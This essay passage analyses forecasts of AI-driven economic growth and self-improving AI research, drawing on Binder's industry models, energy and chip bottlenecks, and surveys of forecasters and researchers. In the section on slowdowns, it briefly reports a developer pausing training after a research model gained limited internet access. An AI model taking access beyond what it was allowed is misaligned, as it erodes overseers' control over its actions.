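Binder uses a different method to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. The US government publishes input-output tables showing what each industry buys from every other, and tables showing what equipment and buildings each industry has. The latest detailed set covers 402 industries in 2017. Binder replaces the workers with robots and computing, keeps all other production methods the same, and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made.

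The calculation uses a model by the mathematician John von Neumann. As *Von Neumann's growth model* (2012) explains, an economy can grow by a factor ρ in each round only if it makes at least ρ times as much of every product as it uses. In symbols,

$$\mathbf{A}s \ge \rho\,\mathbf{B}s$$

where s lists how much each production process operates, **B** lists what the processes use and **A** lists what they make. The maximum growth rate comes from the mix of processes that allows the largest ρ.

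Binder finds that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years when construction delays are included. The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, adds the complications one at a time. The table converts the paper's growth rates into doubling times.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
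| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Higher mining and fuel costs | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, and construction nearly 20% instead of 5%. Robot manufacturing would be only 1.4%. In the technical version, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and computing lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. Growth would still be very fast, but Binder's claim that such an increase would make no significant difference to the growth rate is too strong.

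### An economy with two industries

To see where a growth rate like this comes from, suppose an economy has 100 identical machines, each of which can either build machines or make steel. A machine used for building makes two new machines a year, each from 12 tonnes of steel. A machine used for steelmaking produces 16 tonnes a year. One in ten machines wears out each year.

If too many machines are in the machine works, they run out of steel, and if too few are, steel piles up. With a share f of the machines in the machine works, supply matches demand when

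$$12\times 2f = 16\,(1-f), \quad\text{so}\quad f = 0.4$$

The 60 machines in the steelworks then make 960 tonnes of steel a year, and the other 40 turn that steel into 80 new machines. Ten machines wear out each year, so the economy grows at 70% a year. New machines start work immediately, so growth compounds continuously and the number of machines doubles in ln 2 / 0.7 years, or about one year.

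| Change to the example | Yearly growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 1.0 years |
| The machine works is twice as fast | 90% | 0.8 years |
| Both industries are twice as fast | 150% | 0.5 years |
| Each new machine takes a year to start work | 42% | 1.6 years |
| People take four-fifths of the new machines | 6% | 12 years |

Doubling the machine works' speed helps only a little, because steel becomes scarcer. This also casts doubt on the assumption that halving the cost of robots doubles their growth rate. The bottom row resembles today's economy, in which, according to Binder, people consume about four-fifths of output and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless now because nobody could staff them. If robots can do the work, reinvesting much more becomes worthwhile.

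The example also assumes that 200 machines produce exactly twice as much as 100. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* traces forecasts of explosive growth to this kind of assumption, which economists call constant returns to capital. The assumption is reasonable for copying a machine factory but less so for copying a mine, since the next mine may have poorer ore.

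### Starting from today's economy

Today's economy makes too few machines and too little metal to grow at the maximum rate straight away. Suppose that only ten of the example's 100 machines are in the two growing industries, divided between them as before. The other 90 make consumer goods, and their owners replace them as they wear out. The total then takes 3.4 years to double, because the growing part starts small, but it doubles again in another 1.5 years.

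Binder finds the same pattern in a 71-industry model of the American economy. Overall production takes several years to double. Electricity generation, which is already large and expensive to expand, doubles in about four years and again in another two. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. At first, goods would get more expensive because investors would compete with everyone else for machinery and builders, and factories might even hire more people.

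The version in *The AI Industrial Explosion* keeps consumption from falling below today's level and lets plants run day and night. If half of output goes into investment and new equipment takes half a year to start work, electricity generation doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. The 4.3 years start when AI can already do all the work, so they exclude the time it takes to reach that point.

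### Tasks that stay manual

If people still have to do some tasks, those tasks could limit the whole economy. In Jones and Tonetti's model of "weak links", every task is essential, so even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite.

Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do the remaining ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and by then AI would probably have learned the remaining tasks. But a 20-fold increase is just over four doublings, which would take roughly four to nine years at one to two years each. In slides from January, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that about 2% of the tasks not yet automated become automated each year. At that rate, only 8% to 17% of the remaining tasks would be automated before production needed more workers.

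That rate comes from a period when people did the automating, and automated engineers might be much faster. The slides also call its measurement "heroic". Binder's reply assumes that workers freed by automation can do whatever jobs are left. If the last tasks need rare skills or must be done where few people live, shortages could start well before output has grown 20-fold.

### Chips and supply chains

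Chips may be the biggest gap in the input-output tables. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that advanced chip production is very complex and has long lead times, so it might be the main obstacle to doubling the economy every year. Binder replies that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so companies can make up for long lead times by starting more factories early.

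If demand doubles every year and a chip factory takes three years to build, then each year the industry has to start building eight times as much new capacity as it needs that year. It could afford this if chips were a small enough part of the economy. But the tables record dollars, and money can't immediately buy a second supplier of something that only one company knows how to make. The machines that print the most advanced chips, for example, all come from one Dutch company. Binder accepts that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of the larger industries in the tables. Older chips would be easier to produce in large numbers, and robots might be able to use them for much of their work.

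### Permits and bans

Construction delays slow growth but don't stop it. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an average wait of two years for buildings lengthens the doubling time from about 10 months to 17 when plants run day and night. Waiting for a permit can slow growth less than slow construction does, because a company that applies early hasn't yet paid for the steel and concrete.

A refusal is more serious, though Binder argues that robot factories would move to a neighbouring state or another country, and some government would always accept them because the profits would be enormous. This argument is more convincing for steelworks than for advanced chips, because the few governments that control the key suppliers could restrict growth elsewhere.

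Binder's calculation can't show whether governments and companies would choose this kind of growth. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. Some readers doubted that people would want so many goods. Others replied that countries in an arms race would want factories whatever consumers bought.

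### Metals, oil and sunlight

Metals would get harder to mine only slowly as the economy grew. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that an economy five times today's size would need about twice as much mining equipment per tonne of copper, 2.5 times as much for nickel and only 1.2 times as much for iron. Mining is about 1% of output, so these increases would hardly change the growth rate. Aluminium could also replace copper in most electrical uses.

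Oil is a bigger problem because people have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and quadrupling the economy would use up most of the rest. Burning much more coal would be disastrous for the climate. Running everything on solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half. Binder agrees with a reader that four hours isn't enough.

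Solar panels also limit how fast the economy can grow, because making new panels takes energy that existing panels must first collect. If a power system takes T years to produce the energy that went into it, the economy can't grow faster than 1/T a year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts T at about 1.6 years for a solar-powered version of the 2017 economy, so that economy couldn't double in less than about 1.1 years.

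Solar panels built to last one year instead of 25 would need much less material. Binder designs a system, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, that could generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. After allowing for factories and delays, the energy supply would allow the economy to double in roughly two weeks. But the design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder thinks robots and chips might be harder to speed up because of their long supply chains. So the supply of solar energy doesn't rule out doubling in weeks, but the design isn't evidence that a whole economy could grow that fast.

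### Factories designed for people

Binder's estimate is too low in one respect because it is based on production methods designed for people, and robots don't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that methods better suited to robots would allow a doubling every four to eight months, using only existing or past technology.

Some of the gain would come from less durable machines. If the economy doubles every year, a machine that lasts 30 years is a negligible part of the economy for most of its life, so it would be better to build a cheaper one that wears out sooner. With cheap robot labour, some older production methods would also be better than modern ones. A steel mill from 1947, for example, employed far more people but needed less machinery for each tonne of steel. In Binder's model, the rate at which the American economy could grow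 if labour were free has more than halved since 1947, because companies have replaced workers with expensive equipment.

These adjustments are less certain than the original one-year estimate. The tables include the costs of methods that factories have used, but nobody has tried to run a modern economy on short-lived machines and a mix of methods from different decades.

### What physical growth gives back to AI research

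More factories and power stations would give AI researchers more chips, which would ease the shortage of computing power for experiments and training. More robots would collect more data on physical tasks, and automated laboratories could test new materials and chip designs. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growing supply of energy and computing power to feed back into the intelligence explosion.

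The earlier equation for algorithmic efficiency, A, shows how much this could matter. If AI does all the research and the number of chips is K, the amount of research labour is proportional to A × K, so

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \text{constant}\times K^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

When r, or λ/β, is below 1, progress on fixed chips slows down. But if the number of chips grows at a steady rate g_K, efficiency settles at a steady growth rate of

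$$g_A = \frac{r}{1-r}\,g_K$$

In the earlier example with r at 0.83, the tenth doubling of efficiency took 7.5 months with a fixed supply of chips. If that supply doubled every year, efficiency would eventually double five times a year. Efficiency growth would keep accelerating if chip production also accelerated, as it might if factories became cheaper to build. So even if premise 3 is false, a loop that includes robots and chip factories could sustain its own acceleration, because it would make its own chips.

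However, this help would arrive late. In Binder's model, the first doubling of the economy takes several years, while software could improve a great deal within a year. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* predicts that the software loop will fizzle out as it meets other constraints, and this could happen before many new factories were running. Until those factories opened, AI researchers would have to rely on existing chips and whatever ordinary factories could add.

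The sequence therefore doesn't need self-copying factories if software progress and existing chips are enough to get from automated research to capable robots. Otherwise, the order may have to change, with people and less capable robots building more chip factories before AI can finish automating research.

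## What forecasters expect and what they assume

Forecasters rarely put dates on the whole sequence. Most predict only when AI will automate AI research or office work. Their dates run from 2027 to the middle of the century, but often refer to different events, so comparing them requires knowing how each forecast defines its event.

### The AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In that scenario, an AI makes a year's worth of research breakthroughs every week by late 2027, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, dates superintelligence to early 2028. It adds that the authors' own median estimates at the time were later than 2027.

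The scenario depends on premises 2 and 3. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* describes AI improving enormously over months or years, mainly because better methods get more out of the available chips.

In later forecasts the group has used three milestones:

- **Automated coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI.
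- **Top-expert-dominating AI:** AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

The second milestone is a little easier to reach than premise 2 because it compares whole teams. A team of AIs could do better than a human team through speed and numbers while still being worse than people at choosing questions.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
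| February 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: 2029; co-author Eli Lifland: early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: likely in 2027 |
| November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forward by more than a year. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adopted a new method based on how many times as fast engineers work with AI. The method subtracts 1 from that number, because 1 means no help, and extrapolates the doubling of the remainder. For example, if AI makes engineers three times as fast and the remainder doubles every six months, they will be five times as fast after six months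 and nine times as fast after a year.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also extrapolates revenue. It reports that leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, their revenue would reach $100 trillion a year, roughly the output of the world economy, by about the end of 2031. But nobody knows how much revenue would indicate human-level AI.

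The largest revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take it to mean that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
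|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model that match METR's finding | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolate how much each benchmark point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extrapolate self-reported gains in staff productivity | mid-2028 |

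The dates are close together, but the methods are not independent, because most of them project forward either the recent acceleration at Anthropic or what its staff report about their own work. If the acceleration was a one-time jump, most of these dates are too early. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible errors. They also could not establish why their earlier model had been so wrong.

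Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one exists by the end of 2028. He also reports that Patel, who in 2025 considered continual learning a major obstacle, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

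### Clark's 60%

In *Import AI 455*, a May 2026 essay on automating AI research, Clark gives a 60% or higher chance that AI research without human involvement happens by the end of 2028. The forecast is for an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor autonomously, but not necessarily better or more cheaply than people could. It therefore covers premise 2's requirement of independence, but not its requirements on quality and cost. Clark did not expect this in 2026, but thought a demonstration with a model smaller than the leading ones could come within a year or two.

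The number is a judgement based on many benchmark trends, not the output of a model. One of these trends is METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026, or ten doublings. Many of an AI researcher's tasks take a few hours, which is now within that range.

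Clark considers the evidence convincing for engineering. The forecast assumes that models will become creative enough to come up with ideas if scaling trends continue, or that they won't need much creativity. This is the weakest part of the case, since the agents tested by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues did worst when they had to find a new method or judge their own results. Clark's employer benefits if investors believe the forecast, but readers can check most of the evidence because it is public. The forecast does not depend on premise 3, because AI could automate research without speeding it up much, and it does not cover robots.

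### Eighteen forecasters on a threefold acceleration

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question closer to premise 3: how likely is it that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI will advance as much as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024? They surveyed eight experts in forecasting AI and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects.

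The survey measured progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Doubling both counts as a fourfold advance. A sudden increase in chips could therefore have produced the event without any feedback loop, though both groups thought that unlikely. They thought any rapid acceleration would most likely occur in the later stages of training and in the tools around a model.

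| What the forecasters assume | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption in the second row is close to premise 2, yet neither group thought a threefold acceleration would probably follow from it. The experts did think it would probably follow from a stronger assumption, that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. Much of their doubt was therefore about whether good performance on research projects means that AI can take over the job. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even under the stronger assumption.

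The sample was very small, and answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. METR ran the survey more than a year before its work at Anthropic, so the same people might answer differently now. Even a threefold acceleration would not establish premise 3, because it could level off.

### Interviews with 25 AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, collected researchers' reasons for their views rather than probabilities. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers asked how AI might automate research, what could hold it back, whether companies would release such systems, and what the risks and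 remedies were.

Seventeen interviewees described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more and more of AI research. Most of those at the leading companies saw a fairly clear route through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected to need a conceptual breakthrough. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought AI can already produce plenty of good and bad ideas, and that the difficulty is telling them apart.

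Of the 25 researchers interviewed, 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, but only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. These findings are consistent because a researcher can take the risk seriously while thinking an explosion unlikely.

The difference of opinion between company and university researchers is hard to interpret. Company researchers have seen first-hand sceptics' past predictions fail, but companies also attract believers and benefit from high expectations. Academics told Field and colleagues that academic culture rewards criticism and that raising the subject can damage a researcher's reputation.

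The sample isn't representative. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and recruited many of the 25 participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal contacts. They also defined automated research for participants loosely, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. Today's systems already meet that definition, so agreement that such AI is coming only weakly supports premise 2.

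### Forecasters who expect no explosion

The largest of these surveys gives much later dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts from April and May 2026 of when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The definition requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

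The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it does happen, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying by the 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Superforecasters gave a slightly earlier median date of 2047. The outcome the experts considered most likely for 2040, at 35%, was that AI would matter about as much as electricity. They gave an 11% chance to an effect comparable to the rise of humans.

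The AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance that an event of similar scope will happen before 2028. Part of the gap comes from the wording, since a system could exist for some time before most of a panel agreed that it qualified. The survey also came before METR's assessment. But a gap this large must mostly come from premise 3, because a panel that expected AI research to start accelerating itself soon would have little reason to choose 2050.

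Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, disputes that premise. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects it to progress very fast compared with other technologies, but calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that the loop falls short partly because ideas get harder to find and because keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more resources.

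Naam puts the loop's strength at 0.1 to 0.2, if the essay uses the same measure as Cunningham and colleagues, whose rough estimate was 0.56. A loop of 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the long-run pace by only 11% to 25%. METR's finding at Anthropic, published less than six weeks after Naam's essay, is hard to reconcile with such a weak loop unless METR overestimated the acceleration or AI's share of it. But the finding is compatible with Naam's main conclusion, because a loop of 0.5 would not sustain itself either.

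Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is sceptical about the loop itself and asks what the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be. He also points to the redactions in METR's report and to the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic hoped for in its share sale. These are good reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect, but they don't show that no loop exists. Even Naam thinks there is one in the loose sense that AI helps to build AI.

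### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The best score on a test of software repair was lower than predicted, at 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85%.

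The speed-up of AI research was also behind the scenario. They had overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, so the help they saw at the end of the year was about what they had assumed for the start. Nine months later, the same group calculated from METR's figures that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress may really have accelerated that much, but the two comparisons also used different evidence, and both relied on very uncertain estimates.

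Another comparison, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), still puts the *AI 2027* scenario far ahead of reality. It uses data that OpenAI and Google released about work inside the companies. The tasks that AI completes 80% of the time in the scenario are 111 times as long as those at OpenAI and 114 times as long as those at Google. Forecasts based on benchmark scores are too high by factors of 33 and 41.

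Both results could be right. An AI that can only be trusted with short tasks may still speed up a company a lot if its researchers give it thousands of them. But a superhuman AI researcher has to complete long projects without human help, so Naam's comparison is a stronger objection to the group's 2027 date than to its estimate of the present speed-up.

Cautious forecasters have also been wrong, but by underestimating progress. In late 2025, the median expert in Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In the spring survey, experts expected AI to manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and a model reached 3.1 hours before the survey ended. Benchmark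 scores have generally improved faster than AI's performance in real work, so these errors are a better reason to distrust the panel's short-term forecasts than its date for AGI.

### Which forecasts include robots

Clark's forecast covers only AI research, and the definitions of top-expert-dominating AI and of the panel's AGI cover only non-physical work. *AI 2027* goes further. Astral Codex Ten puts the automation of most of the economy at about 2029, roughly a year after superintelligence. This is very fast compared with Binder's estimate that an automated economy would need several years for its first doubling. In 2025 Kokotajlo was less definite about 2030, telling The Star that, if things went well, most people's lives might be much the same while robot factories in special economic zones made everything they needed.

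METR's pilot study included a rough test of physical change: whether the world's energy consumption would double or halve within a year. The median expert gave every extreme event in the survey at least an 18% chance, while the median superforecaster gave less than 0.5%. A gap remained even when forecasters assumed that AI would accelerate threefold or tenfold. The superforecasters cited technical and physical barriers and human intervention. They could accept premises 2 and 3 and still expect the physical world to change slowly.

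The roboticist Rodney Brooks expects a much longer delay. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, and that walking humanoids will be unsafe near people unless somebody invents new mechanical systems. He argues that companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing from it. Brooks has built humanoids since 1992 and ran a company that sold thousands of legless ones to factories. He judges that his 2018 predictions about robots, cars and space travel held up well and were, if anything, too optimistic.

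Brooks wrote this before the advances of autumn 2026. The trial at Mercedes-Benz has weakened one of his complaints, that humanoids had shown no practical work. The poor results with light bulbs, rubbish bags and laundry still fit his prediction about hands. That prediction is hard to test, because he allows for marked improvement and doesn't say what score would be too good to call pathetic. His main assumption is that ideas will keep moving from laboratories into products at the speed he has seen over 50 years. Automated researchers might change that speed, so his forecast and *AI 2027* disagree mainly about the steps that come before robots.

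Two other forecasts are less demanding, and neither requires automated AI research. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 112 forecasters put the probability at 74% that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video will cost under $20,000 before 2030. Such a robot could still do few tasks well. In *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023), experts predicted on average that machines could take over 39% of the time spent on a domestic task within ten years. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) gives no date and ties the speed of progress to good training data, better simulation and an understanding of the physical world.

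Forecasts also need separate dates for capability and widespread use. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) assume that robots can already do most manual work and ask how quickly factories and suppliers could produce them.

Some sceptics think this kind of deployment will set the pace for AI as a whole. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a version of this view in which chips limit AI research, while regulation and factory construction times limit automation. AI gets a little better, automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and uses the new chips to improve again. This loop takes decades and includes robots from the start, and automated research is only one part of it.

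Brooks cites self-driving taxis as evidence that deployment is slow. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but some stopped to request confirmation from a person. The requests piled up and the waiting cars blocked junctions. The cars had seemed to work without human help because there had usually been enough staff to answer. Brooks thinks making something work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than making it work for the first few dozen customers.

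### Multiplying the links

To estimate the chance of the whole sequence, one can multiply the probabilities of its links. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 0.8 chance that AI learns continually, a 0.7 chance that such AI automates AI research, a 0.5 chance that automated research then sustains its own acceleration, and a 0.6 chance that the resulting AI masters robots without human engineers. The product is

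$$0.8\times 0.7\times 0.5\times 0.6 \approx 0.17$$

This is correct only if each number assumes that all the earlier links have held. People often estimate each link separately instead, and then the product can be far too low, because the links share causes. Suppose it is equally likely that AI methods carry over easily to new kinds of problems and that they carry over poorly:

| Link | Methods carry over easily | Methods carry over poorly | Average |
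|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Automated research | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.7 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Robots without human engineers | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.6 |
| All four | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Each link has the same average probability as before, but the chance of the whole sequence is 30% instead of 17%. If the first three links hold, methods probably carry over easily, which makes the fourth more likely.

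In METR's pilot study, experts gave a threefold acceleration a 20% chance, but more than 50% if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Multiplying the 20% by the chance of automated research would therefore count the doubts about automation twice. Davidson likewise thinks METR's report on Anthropic is evidence about both steps, strongly supporting an earlier date for full automation and moderately supporting an intelligence explosion afterwards.

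A shared cause can also make one premise more likely and another less likely. If weaker AI systems make most of the easy discoveries on the way to full automation (premise 2), fewer will remain to drive the feedback loop in premise 3.

Some steps can also be reached without the ones before them. In the first set of numbers, if AI that can't learn continually still has a 0.5 chance of automating research, the chance of automated research is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66, instead of 0.56, and the chance of reaching the last step rises from 17% to 20%. Alternative routes make a much larger difference for robots. If human engineers have a 0.5 chance of producing very capable robots whenever the sequence fails, the overall chance of such robots is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.5, or about 58%. Capable robots could therefore be likely even if the sequence is unlikely, and their arrival would be weak evidence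 that the sequence had happened.

### Slowdown as an assumption

A forecast can also fail because people decide to slow down. Lifland and colleagues assume in their 2027 forecast that nobody slows down substantially, yet they publish it partly to persuade companies and governments to pause. If they succeed, the date will be wrong even if their model was right. In August, the group had already published proposals for pacing American AI development, and AI Futures Project lists testimony that Kokotajlo gave to a Senate subcommittee in September.

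OpenAI has already paused some of its AI development twice. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) reported a two-week pause in some of the company's reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for pacing AI development, though his call does not commit the company to doing so. Pauses this short barely affect a forecast for 2027, but they show that developers choose whether to continue at full speed. Forecasters should therefore estimate the probability of that choice separately.

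Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one. If a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall figure is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. A forecaster who assumes no slowdown would say 60%, and one who accounts for the chance of a slowdown would say 45%, though they may agree completely about the technology.

Faster progress probably also makes a slowdown more likely, since alarming results and accidents give people reasons to act. That would make very early dates less likely than a purely technical model implies. A slowdown would also affect some links in the sequence more than others. Limits on training the most capable models would delay automated research, but engineers could keep improving robots with existing models, so robots might come first.
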